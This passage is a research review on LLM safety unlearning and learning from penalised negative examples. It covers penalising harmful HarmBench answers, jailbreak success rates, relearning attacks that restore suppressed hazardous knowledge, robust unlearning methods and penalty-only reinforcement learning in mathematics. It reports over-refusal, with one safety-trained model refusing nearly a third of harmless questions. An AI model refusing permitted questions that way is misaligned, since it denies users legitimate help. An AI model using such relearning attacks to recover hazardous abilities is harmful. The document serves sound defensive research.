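In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied a method much like NPO to harmful answers from another model. They took 100 questions from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and had an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B answer them. They then penalised those answers in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while also training both models on refusals and 1,000 ordinary conversations. None of the training data contained a jailbreak.

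The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers under ten hand-written jailbreaks, both for the 100 training questions and for 100 other HarmBench questions. It also shows how often they refused harmless questions that look dangerous. The models in the "no safety training" rows trained only on the ordinary conversations.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, training questions | Harmful answers, unseen questions | Harmless questions refused |
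|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no safety training | 65.4% | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama, refusals only | 56.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama, refusals and penalty | 0.1% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, no safety training | 73.2% | 74.2% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, refusals only | 23.2% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| Mistral, refusals and penalty | 1.5% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

The penalty worked almost as well on the unseen questions as on the training questions. Some automated attacks remained more effective, succeeding on up to 15% of unseen questions for Llama and 26% for Mistral. A classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5% judged the answers, so the smallest percentages are imprecise. General knowledge barely suffered, with Llama's MMLU score falling from 67.8 to 67.4. But the penalised Llama refused nearly a third of the harmless questions.

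Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this spread a ripple effect and describe it as the model implicitly unlearning harmful knowledge that it never saw in training. A simpler description, that the model learned a general rule against writing that kind of answer, fits their evidence at least as well. They found that harmful answers share stock phrases and have similar internal representations in the model. Training lowered the probability of the standard opening "Here" from 0.23 to almost zero for one unseen harmful question, but left it at 0.93 for a question about business etiquette in Japan. The models still gave detailed answers to at least 97% of harmless questions on related subjects, so they had kept much of the underlying knowledge.

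As in the experiment with made-up identifiers, a general rule would be good news about content leaks, because the model wouldn't need to remember particular answers.

The experiment doesn't test what happens when the harmful answers contain knowledge the trained model lacks. The model that wrote the answers was about the same size as the two models trained against them, and closely related to one of those models. Before the penalty, the answers to the unseen questions had a perplexity of 1.71 under Llama and 1.84 under Mistral, or average losses of 0.54 and 0.61 per token. Both losses are well below 1.0, the threshold at which Starling's recipe treated an answer as unfamiliar. So the penalty mostly acted on text that the models could nearly have written themselves. After the penalty, perplexity rose to more than 500,000 for both models, but nobody ran a recovery test on the results.

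### Knowledge that comes back

Other researchers have tested whether unlearned facts can be recovered, and most of the knowledge came back. Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on other, unrelated forgotten facts, using datasets such as 20th-century events and their years. They used plain prose for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that an unlearning method couldn't succeed just by disrupting one format.

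Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on pretrained facts, and recovery remained a serious problem when unlearning was more aggressive. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of one method until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the unlearned material.

The exception was a set of random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers added to the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. This is close to no recovery, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% on the multiple-choice questions after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to undo. They warn that experiments with fine-tuned facts may exaggerate how well unlearning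 works on knowledge from pretraining.

This warning applies to TOFU, since the model also learns about its fictitious authors through fine-tuning. For harmful negatives, though, it may be mildly reassuring. If a weak model picks up a fact from a stronger model's penalised answer, it does so during fine-tuning, so the fact may be easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. This is only a guess from one dataset, and most of the birthdays came back too with the third method, which scrambles a model's internal activations on the text to be forgotten.

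A model can recover forgotten knowledge without being retrained on any of the forgotten facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, made Llama 3 8B forget biology using two methods, one based on gradient ascent and the other the scrambling method, RMU. They then fine-tuned the models on general web text.

| Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web text |
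|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

They trained for 1,000 steps, but in most cases 100 were enough. That is too little training on general text to teach a model biology again, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. It remained even though gradient ascent had damaged the model badly, raising its perplexity on ordinary web text from 13.6 to 2,870. Prompting alone also recovered some of the knowledge. When Doshi and Stickland put five answered questions about college chemistry before each biology question, the gradient-ascent model's accuracy rose to 39.6%.

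The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an even easier attack, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. Gradient ascent and RMU therefore seem to act much like refusal training, which leaves knowledge in place and makes the model less likely to show it.

### Stronger methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are considerably more robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses Deeb and Roger's test on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The original Llama 3.1 8B scores 57.6% on these questions, compared with 25% for guessing.

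| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Counting only the score above the guessing level, retraining restored about 91% of the original score after RMU, but only about 20% after the best combination. That combination lowered the MMLU score only from 65.1 to 64.7.

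MLP Breaking changes the outputs of the network's layers on the forbidden text so that they no longer resemble the original ones. The two additions try to make such changes harder to reverse. Inside a network, a text becomes a long list of numbers, and a few directions in that space account for most of the variation between texts. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the model along these dominant directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified model, the share that retraining reverses along one direction is roughly

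1 − e^(−c × variance × steps)

where c is a constant. If a dominant direction is 95% restored after some number of steps, a direction with a hundredth of the variance is only 3% restored. CIR, an earlier technique, removes the dominant directions from each training update. MCU, the new one, removes them when computing the loss. CIR did most of the work here, and MCU added little without it.

A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. To try to avoid this, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, repeatedly simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and apply the resulting change to both the model they are protecting and an unprotected reference. They train the protected model to keep the forbidden facts suppressed after the change, but otherwise to match the changed reference, so it doesn't have to resist useful learning.

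On average, this cut relearning by about 30 percentage points after harmful fine-tuning and by 10 after harmless fine-tuning. It also raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. When they left the reference unchanged, relearning was similarly low, but the models learned new tasks less well than before the defence. A test that measured only relearning would not have shown that difference. One of their two benchmarks is TOFU, so Deeb and Roger's warning about fine-tuned facts applies to part of this result.

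So by late 2026, retraining no longer automatically restores nearly all the unlearned knowledge. But these results measure only what particular attacks recovered, and another attack might recover more. When Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to resist fine-tuning, they recovered the knowledge by trying a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. Another approach, distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one, also slows relearning.

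### Penalising facts the model never learned

The same penalties have a different effect when the model has nothing to forget. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, studied this by dividing up the facts about 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. For each author, they used 15 of the 20 questions and answers, five in each of these groups:

- **Known and penalised.** The model learned these answers in fine-tuning, and the researchers then penalised them.
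- **Known and left alone.** The model learned these too, but the researchers never penalised them.
- **Unknown and penalised.** The model never trained on these answers before the researchers penalised them.

The model, Llama 2 7B, also learned all 20 answers about each of the other 180 authors, and it was supposed to keep those answers. The researchers then ran gradient ascent twice, once on the 100 known answers alone and once on those plus the 100 unknown ones. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers after 60 steps.

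| Answers | Before | Known answers penalised | Known and unknown answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and penalised | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known and left alone | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown answers barely changed how far the probability of the known ones fell, but it did much more damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The probability of the answers about the other 180 authors fell to 0.412 with the unknown answers included, compared with 0.658 without them.

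Kim and colleagues explain this with a formula for the collateral damage of a single step. The gradient g of a text's loss is a list of numbers showing how strongly the loss rises with each weight. A gradient-ascent step with learning rate η moves the weights along the gradient of the penalised text, so the loss on the text to be kept changes by approximately

η × (g_penalised · g_kept)

With equal numbers of known and unknown answers, this splits into

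η × ½ (g_known · g_kept) + η × ½ (g_unknown · g_kept)

Suppose the network has only two weights and η is 0.01. Let g_kept be (1, 2), g_known (3, −1) and g_unknown (2, 3). The known answers' overlap with the kept text is 3 − 2 = 1, and the unknown answers' overlap is 2 + 6 = 8. The step therefore raises the loss on the kept text by 0.005 + 0.04 = 0.045, and almost all of that increase comes from the unknown answers.

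In the experiment, the overlap was much larger for the unknown answers throughout training. Kim and colleagues argue that the penalty on an unknown answer has no stored fact to act on, so it affects general abilities instead. Part of the difference may simply be that the unknown answers received a much stronger push at the start. The gradient-ascent push on a token is one minus its probability, and the model initially gave known answers a probability of about 0.995, so they received almost no push.

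The size of the gradient is probably not the whole explanation, though. Kim and colleagues also compared three larger forget sets, produced in different ways, and measured how closely the *direction* of the unknown facts' gradient matched that of the kept text, where 1 means identical. The kept text had a loss of 0.45 before unlearning.

| Share of forget set unknown to the model | Match in direction | Increase in loss on kept text |
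|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The main comparison has two weaknesses. First, the probabilities exaggerate the practical difference. For the other authors, the share of the correct answer that appeared in the model's output was 0.640 when the researchers penalised only known answers and 0.609 when they added unknown ones. Second, the larger forget set contained twice as many answers, so a run with 200 known answers would have shown more clearly that the damage came from penalising unknown ones.

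This gives developers a reason to be careful with a stronger model's harmful answers even if no knowledge leaks. For a weak model, such answers are a forget set made up partly of material it never learned. Penalising that material could reduce the model's general ability without removing any knowledge, which may partly explain the drop in Starling's MMLU score.

### Did the unknown answers become less likely?

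The experiment also came close to measuring a content leak. The researchers penalised 100 answers that the model had never seen, but they didn't report what happened to the probability of those answers. It almost certainly fell. By the same formula, a step changes the loss on the unknown answers by

η × ½ (g_known · g_unknown) + η × ½ (g_unknown · g_unknown)

The last term multiplies a gradient by itself, so it is always positive. The loss would fall only if the known answers contributed a large gradient in the opposite direction, and at the start their gradient was almost zero.

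If the penalised unknown answers became less likely, that wouldn't prove the model had stored anything about them, because nearly everything it knew about fictitious authors became less likely too. The important comparison is with similar answers that the model had neither learned nor been penalised for. Kim and colleagues left out five such questions for each of the 20 authors as irrelevant to their study. If the probability of the 100 penalised unknown answers fell further than that of these 100 unused ones, the model kept a trace of which answers were penalised.

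Researchers could then run a recovery test on the penalised unknown answers. Some facts about an author might be guessable from others, and researchers could measure how much that matters by comparing the results with the control model. The experiment would be small, since each of the paper's unlearning runs took about ten minutes on one GPU. It would also be closer to the real question than the password experiment because it uses ordinary sentences.

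### Unfamiliar and unusual are different

An earlier study, *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024), appears at first to contradict the finding that penalising unfamiliar text does a lot of harm to the model. It trained a small model to translate between English and German, and added random ten-character strings and extra sentence pairs to the training data, each appearing once, ten times or a hundred times. It then used gradient ascent to remove either 512 strings or 512 sentence pairs.

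The random strings took more steps to unlearn, but unlearning them hardly affected translation quality. Unlearning ordinary sentence pairs quickly made the translations worse.

However, the strings had all appeared in training, so the model had something to forget, and they were unlike anything it needed for translation. Kim and colleagues' unknown answers were new to the model but otherwise looked just like the answers it was supposed to keep. Both results fit the formula if the damage depends on how closely the penalised text resembles the text to be kept.

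Baluta and colleagues' other measurements support this. When they unlearned ordinary sentence pairs, the model also partly forgot similar pairs from its training data, while similar pairs from outside the training data hardly changed. Unlearning some random strings had less effect on the other strings.

A stronger model's harmful answer probably resembles Kim and colleagues' unknown answers more than a random string. An ulmet recipe is fluent prose in the same form as thousands of harmless recipes, with a few unfamiliar details. Penalising the whole recipe could therefore damage the model's ability to write ordinary ones.

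The random strings are more relevant to arbitrary details such as the quantity of flour. Suppressing one string while mostly sparing others could leave the same kind of trace as the password experiment did. But Baluta and colleagues' model had already learned the strings by imitation, so their experiment doesn't show that a penalty alone would create such a trace.

### The case for a model's own outputs

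Developers can avoid much of this problem by penalising the trained model's own harmful answers. A model's answer depends on its weights, its prompt and the random choices made during sampling, and the random choices carry no information about the world. If neither the weights nor the prompt contain the right amount of chestnut flour for a recipe, the model may still write "40 grams" by luck, but nothing in the text shows that 40 is right and 50 is wrong. The model's answers therefore can't contain information about a fact that is absent from both its weights and its prompt.

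Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, a fact has been removed from a model if the weights would be the same whichever answer to the question were true. If the developer then trains the model on its own answers, the fact stays removed, provided nothing else in the process depends on the truth. Training on a stronger model's answer breaks this condition, because that answer depends on weights that contain the fact.

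Selection can let some information in. Suppose the weak model writes 16 ulmet recipes, each with a different amount of flour, and a judge who knows the real recipe picks one of them as the negative example. The judge's choice distinguishes between at most 16 possibilities, so it adds at most

log₂ 16 = 4 bits

If the judge labels each of the 16 recipes as good or bad, the limit rises to 16 bits. By comparison, if the weak model gives "40" a probability of 0.001, that number alone in a stronger model's answer supplies about 10 bits, and the answer may contain many such details.

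These are upper limits, and training would probably extract far less. A judge that looks only for harmfulness, without checking whether the recipe is right, would reveal even less about the flour. But the limits apply to each prompt separately, so over thousands of prompts a knowledgeable judge could in principle pass on a great deal.

Penalising a model's own outputs should also cause less squeezing and collateral damage than penalising unfamiliar answers, because the model assigns high probability to most of the text in its own outputs. A weak model's harmful answers may be poor, but if it can't write the dangerous details, there is little reason to teach it to withhold them.

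In *Adversarial DPO*, Kim and Lee (2024) trained chatbots on their own outputs in this way. They used a special token to make the model write toxic replies, which became the unwanted responses in the training data. The resulting models were more robust in harmful conversations with little loss of quality, and training was more stable than with ordinary DPO. Toxicity is mostly a matter of tone, so this is evidence that training on a model's own outputs can change its behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the method keeps dangerous facts out of the trained model.

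Kim and colleagues' own unlearning method, CONFS, deals with facts. It prompts the model five times to list everything it remembers about a person. GPT-4o splits the replies into single facts and identifies gaps, and the model answers follow-up questions. GPT-4o then turns the facts into questions, and the model answers each one five times. If these answers contradict the original claim too often, the method discards that claim. For the 20 fictitious authors, this reduced 757 questions to 300.

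When the researchers penalised these 300 answers with gradient ascent, the average probability fell from 0.990 to 0.372 for the facts to be forgotten and from 0.989 to 0.621 for the facts to be kept. Penalising the original 400 training answers instead lowered these averages to 0.303 and 0.331. Using the model's own answers was therefore nearly as effective for forgetting and did much less damage to the facts to be kept.

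GPT-4o, a stronger model, edits the text, so it could introduce facts of its own. Its instructions forbid this, and the consistency check should catch most of the facts that the weak model can't reproduce. Small open models used in place of GPT-4o gave forget sets of almost the same quality, so one of them would be the safer choice for harmful answers.

### Limits of using own outputs

A model's answers don't cover everything it knows. By a strict count, the CONFS questions matched only 38% of the facts the researchers had originally taught the model, though some of the others appeared in pieces. Penalising some facts about an author also didn't make the model forget the rest. In the three-group experiment, the unpenalised facts became less likely at about the same rate as facts about unrelated authors.

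In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, by contrast, the effect of penalising 100 answers spread to unseen topics. The results probably differ because refusing to write harmful answers is one general behaviour, while each fact about an author is separate. A developer could easily see a model refuse on new topics and wrongly conclude that the facts had been removed.

A model's own outputs can also contain new facts if the prompt supplies them. A request to explain why ulmets need exactly 40 grams of chestnut flour states the quantity, and the model will probably repeat it in its answer. This is a risk when a stronger model or an expert writes the prompts, or when the model can look things up before answering. Developers should therefore check the prompts for dangerous details as carefully as the answers.

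The information argument also covers only what the weights contain, not how easily someone can extract it. Doshi and Stickland's models regained their biology knowledge after training on general web text that taught them almost no biology. Training on a model's own answers could similarly bring out knowledge that the model had but rarely showed. In the DPO experiments that accidentally made models refuse less, the models had written all the training answers themselves. So even a developer who trains a model only on its own outputs still needs to test whether the model has become more willing or more able to give harmful answers.

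## Penalised mistakes in mathematics: gaining ability from negative examples

A model's own answers can't supply facts it lacks, but training against them may still make it better at a task. Mathematics is a good place to test this because a program can check each final answer, so researchers know which negative examples are wrong and can measure whether the model improves.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

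In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Every token in a solution scores +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied the two scores separately. The loss for a problem is minus the average score:

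loss = −(probability of a right answer) + (probability of a wrong answer)

Training on only the first term rewards right answers, and training on only the second penalises wrong ones.

The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. If the model wrote unlimited solutions to every problem, rewarding the right ones and penalising the wrong ones would push its weights in the same direction. But it wrote only eight per problem. Rewarding the few right solutions among them favours those over other right solutions, while penalising the wrong ones leaves the model free to solve the problem in any other way.

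This equivalence holds only when the model being trained samples the solutions from its own distribution. If the solutions are a fixed set from another model, the probability removed from wrong answers does not necessarily go to right ones.

### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark. One version learned only from its wrong answers and another only from its right ones. For comparison, they trained other versions with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that learn from both.

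They tested the models on other MATH problems and on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
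|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |

Training only on penalised wrong answers raised Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO did. Pass@256 did not change on MATH, and its rise on AIME 2025 from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to two of the 30 problems. The model mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

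An experiment with Qwen3-4B shows more directly that penalising mistakes can be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. This model can answer with or without reasoning at length first, and Zhu and colleagues trained it only in the non-reasoning mode. Penalties alone raised its Pass@1 on MATH in that mode to 94.0%, almost equal to the 94.5% that the original model achieved in its reasoning mode. Rewarding right answers alone brought no improvement.

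### Why it can work

A penalty moves probability mostly to alternatives the model already favours, so the model improves if the right answer is among them. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe penalty-only training as refining existing knowledge rather than adding new behaviour.

The paper derives a push of p × (1 − p) on the logit of a penalised token with probability p. This can be read as the gradient-ascent push, 1 − p, multiplied by how often the model writes the token. Ordinary grammar gets little push because the model is nearly certain of it. A very improbable token also gets little push on average, because the model hardly ever writes it.

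Improbable tokens lose their protection when the training text comes from a stronger model. If a weak model gives the "40" in an ulmet recipe a probability of 0.001, that token will appear in about one in a thousand of its own recipes, so the average push on it is about 0.001. The stronger model's recipes always contain the token, so it gets nearly the full push every time.

Penalising a model's own mistakes also ends naturally, because once the model stops making a mistake, there are no new examples of it to penalise. Training on a fixed collection of harmful answers can keep penalising them after the model has stopped producing such answers.

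Zhu and colleagues found, though, that even a model trained on its own mistakes got noticeably worse after hundreds of penalty-only updates. Adding right answers at a tenth of the normal weight prevented this and raised Pass@1 on MATH to 76.6%, equal to PPO's.

### Models and tasks where it fails

Penalties alone don't help much when a model starts out bad at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the same kinds of training on mathematics and on varied logic puzzles.

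| Model and task | Before | Wrong answers only | Right answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic puzzles | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

Most penalties in the puzzle task give the model almost no usable information, which helps explain the results. If 98.5% of a model's answers are wrong, learning that a particular answer is wrong supplies only about 0.02 bits, compared with about 6 bits for learning that an answer is right.

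More than half of the 28-point gain in mathematics from penalties may also have little to do with which answers were wrong. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen random scores, its accuracy still rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. Rewarding only the format of its answers raised it to 55.3%.

Qwen had also probably seen some of the test problems before. Given the first 80% of a problem's text, it completed the rest word for word for 40% of the problems. But Llama also improved with penalties alone, from 60.4% to 67.2%, on a set of puzzles about invented operations, where Wu and colleagues found no sign of earlier exposure. They conclude that a model's initial ability matters more than whether it has seen the test.

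*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan et al., 2025) tested penalty-only training on three models with a larger set of mathematics problems. It helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than training on both correct and incorrect answers. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. A third model, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, got worse. The paper concludes that the earlier finding applies only to certain models.

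Longer training may explain part of the disagreement. Tang, Zhan and colleagues trained for 300 steps, apparently with 16 updates per step based on their settings, or nearly 5,000 updates in total. Zhu and colleagues had already seen a decline after hundreds of updates.

GRPO also has difficulty when a model gets every attempt at a problem wrong. It scores each answer against the average for the same problem, so equally wrong answers all score zero. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a judge model to assess the individual steps and give better wrong solutions higher scores. Training only on groups of wrong answers then improved results on four mathematics benchmarks. But the judge provides information about which steps were sound, so the gain doesn't come from penalties alone.

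### When a penalty sharpens the choice

Penalty-only training kept the models' answers varied in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but a penalty can also make a model favour one alternative more strongly. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a single update on a model's logits in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*. A stronger penalty lowers the penalised token's probability further, and never spreads the remaining probability more evenly among the other tokens.

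Suppose a model gives a wrong token a probability of 50% and two alternatives 40% and 10%. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 raises the alternatives' logits by 0.4 and 0.1, so the more likely alternative goes from 4 times as likely as the other to 5.4 times. This shift helps if the more likely alternative is correct and hurts otherwise.

Penalising a token can make the whole distribution more or less concentrated, depending largely on how probable the token was. Tang, Zhan and colleagues found that stronger penalties on high-probability tokens made the model less certain overall, while stronger penalties on low-probability tokens made it more certain. A stronger model's answer contains more unlikely tokens, so penalising that answer is more likely to cause squeezing.

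Yeo and colleagues also tested where penalties are most useful. They took wrong solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base, cut each one off at a point where the model had been confident or uncertain, and had the model continue 64 times. The continuations reached the right answer 7.0% of the time from confident points and 16.3% of the time from uncertain ones. This suggests that penalties should focus on confident mistakes and mostly spare uncertain points, where the model recovers more often.

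The training results matched this. In all three setups, rewards for right answers focused on uncertain tokens. Average accuracy on six competition benchmarks was 31.0% when penalties focused on confident tokens, 26.7% when they were spread evenly across tokens, and 25.4% when they focused on uncertain tokens.

A weak model is unlikely to be confident about a detail it has never learned, so penalties on that detail are the kind that helped least in mathematics.

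### Wrong answers the model did not write

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used wrong answers from outside the model, though to school science questions instead of mathematics. They trained two copies of a model separately, one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong ones. Both copies learned by ordinary imitation, so neither received a penalty. The negative examples counted against an answer only at the end, when the researchers scored each option:

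score = log-likelihood from the right-answer copy − log-likelihood from the wrong-answer copy

In one question about which substance is a compound, the right answer is table salt and a plausible wrong answer is salt water. Suppose the right-answer copy gives log-likelihoods of −1.2 for table salt and −1.0 for salt water, so it ranks the wrong answer higher. If the wrong-answer copy gives −1.5 and −0.8, subtracting these from the right-answer copy's values gives scores of 0.3 for table salt and −0.2 for salt water, so the combination picks table salt.

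Mistral-7B, the main model, started at 60% accuracy. Imitating 6,615 right answers raised this gradually to 66%, while subtracting the wrong-answer copy's score raised it to 81%. Most of the increase to 81%, nearly 15 points, came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, a difference of only eight updates. Doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one point.

The combination did almost as well when the researchers replaced the copy trained on right answers with the original model, so that training was hardly necessary. They argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much information about the test questions, so the model must already have had the knowledge needed to answer them but given too much probability to plausible alternatives.

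They also varied the wrong answers. Some were wrong options for the same question (such as "salt water" for the compound question), some were answers to other science questions (such as "reduce the energy requirements"), and some were text from an unrelated test (such as "is playing the piano").

The plausible near-misses helped most, but even the unrelated text, which can't have taught the model any science, raised accuracy to about 70%. Subtracting the wrong-answer copy's score may partly correct for phrases that a language model gives high probability whatever the question.

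Near-misses also taught the wrong-answer copy to distinguish right answers from plausible wrong ones. During training, it gave plausible wrong answers more probability and right answers less, although it had never trained on a right answer. So a model can learn something about right answers from near-misses, at least when it already has the relevant knowledge.

The method only chooses between ready-made answers, and Hamdan and Yuret note that it can't easily write text. It would also be a risky way to use harmful completions, because the wrong-answer copy is trained to imitate its negative examples. A developer who used harmful answers this way would be training a model to write them.

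### Plausible mistakes in preference training

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained models using DPO with near-misses as the rejected answers. The near-misses came from a separate Qwen model, which they had rewarded most for neat, coherent solutions that ended in a wrong answer. For the chosen answers, they used each model's own right answers.

The convincing mistakes were mostly false facts or misapplied theorems within otherwise coherent reasoning, while the ordinary mistakes had more obvious errors of logic. In three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, penalising convincing mistakes raised average scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points, while penalising ordinary mistakes lowered them. One of the three models had 3 billion weights and was trained on rejected answers from a 7-billion-weight model, so the rejected answers came from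 a larger model, as they would in a recipe like Starling's. However, the gains are small and may be partly due to chance.

A side experiment by Di and colleagues comes closest to showing what happens when the rejected answers are right. They no longer required the separate model's answers to be wrong, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning.

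| Rejected answers | Mathematics | Other science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 33.3% | 57.9% |
| Plausible and wrong | 34.5% | 61.8% |
| Plausible, right or wrong | 27.0% | 49.8% |

Di and colleagues suggest that when the preferred and rejected answers are both right, the model can't learn anything from the contrast. But that alone would leave its scores roughly unchanged, and they fell well below the original model's. Penalising right answers may have pushed the model away from good solutions. It may also have made the preferred answers less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement, since two right solutions to a problem are often similar. Di and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected answers were right, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

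Wrong solutions can also be worth imitating. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to imitate another model's solutions to mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on mathematics rose from 41.0% to 53.5%, whether the solutions had right or wrong final answers. The researchers point out that a solution with a wrong answer may still have many valid steps.

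This result calls for caution because many of the solutions marked wrong may have been right. Tian and colleagues had a Gemini model classify 3,660 errors, and it attributed 2,599 of them to the grading rather than the solution. But the general point still applies to harmful answers under warning labels, since a model can learn everything else in a recipe that has one wrong quantity.

### Correct and flawed harmful answers

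The negative examples in mathematics are wrong answers, so training a model to avoid them can lead it towards right ones. When a developer penalises a harmful answer that is correct, the model instead moves away from the right procedure.

Jailbroken answers often contain errors, though, and a flawed harmful answer might act as a near-miss. Suppose a weak model is undecided between three amounts of chestnut flour for an ulmet, and the right amount is 40 grams. The table shows the model's probability for each amount after one gradient-ascent step of size 1.

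| Amount | Before | Correct recipe penalised ("40") | Flawed recipe penalised ("60") |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 50.0% | 67.7% | 31.8% |
| "40" | 30.0% | 12.2% | 42.5% |
| "80" | 20.0% | 20.1% | 25.6% |

Penalising the correct recipe makes the model more confident in its wrong guess, whereas penalising the flawed recipe makes the right amount the model's most likely answer. An ordinary safety test wouldn't reveal this if the model also learned to refuse.

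This is an inference from the mathematics results, and nobody seems to have tested it on harmful answers. The effect may be small, because the weak model must already assign a fair probability to the right amount, or nearly all the probability taken from "60" will go elsewhere. The models in these experiments mostly got better at what they could already do, and penalties didn't help on tasks where they started near zero.

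Most of a flawed recipe may also be correct. Penalising the whole text pushes the model away from the correct steps along with the wrong one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the correct steps also appear in right answers, where rewards can offset the penalty. But in safety training, the chosen answer is usually a refusal, which contains none of those steps.

Developers also don't normally sort harmful answers by whether they would work. They may penalise "40" in some recipes and "60" in others, and the effects can partly cancel. The result would depend on how often the stronger model was right. A developer who kept only the failed recipes, hoping they were safer to train on, would make the data more like a checker's list of mistakes. Those recipes might be more informative negative examples for a weak model that was already close to the right recipe.
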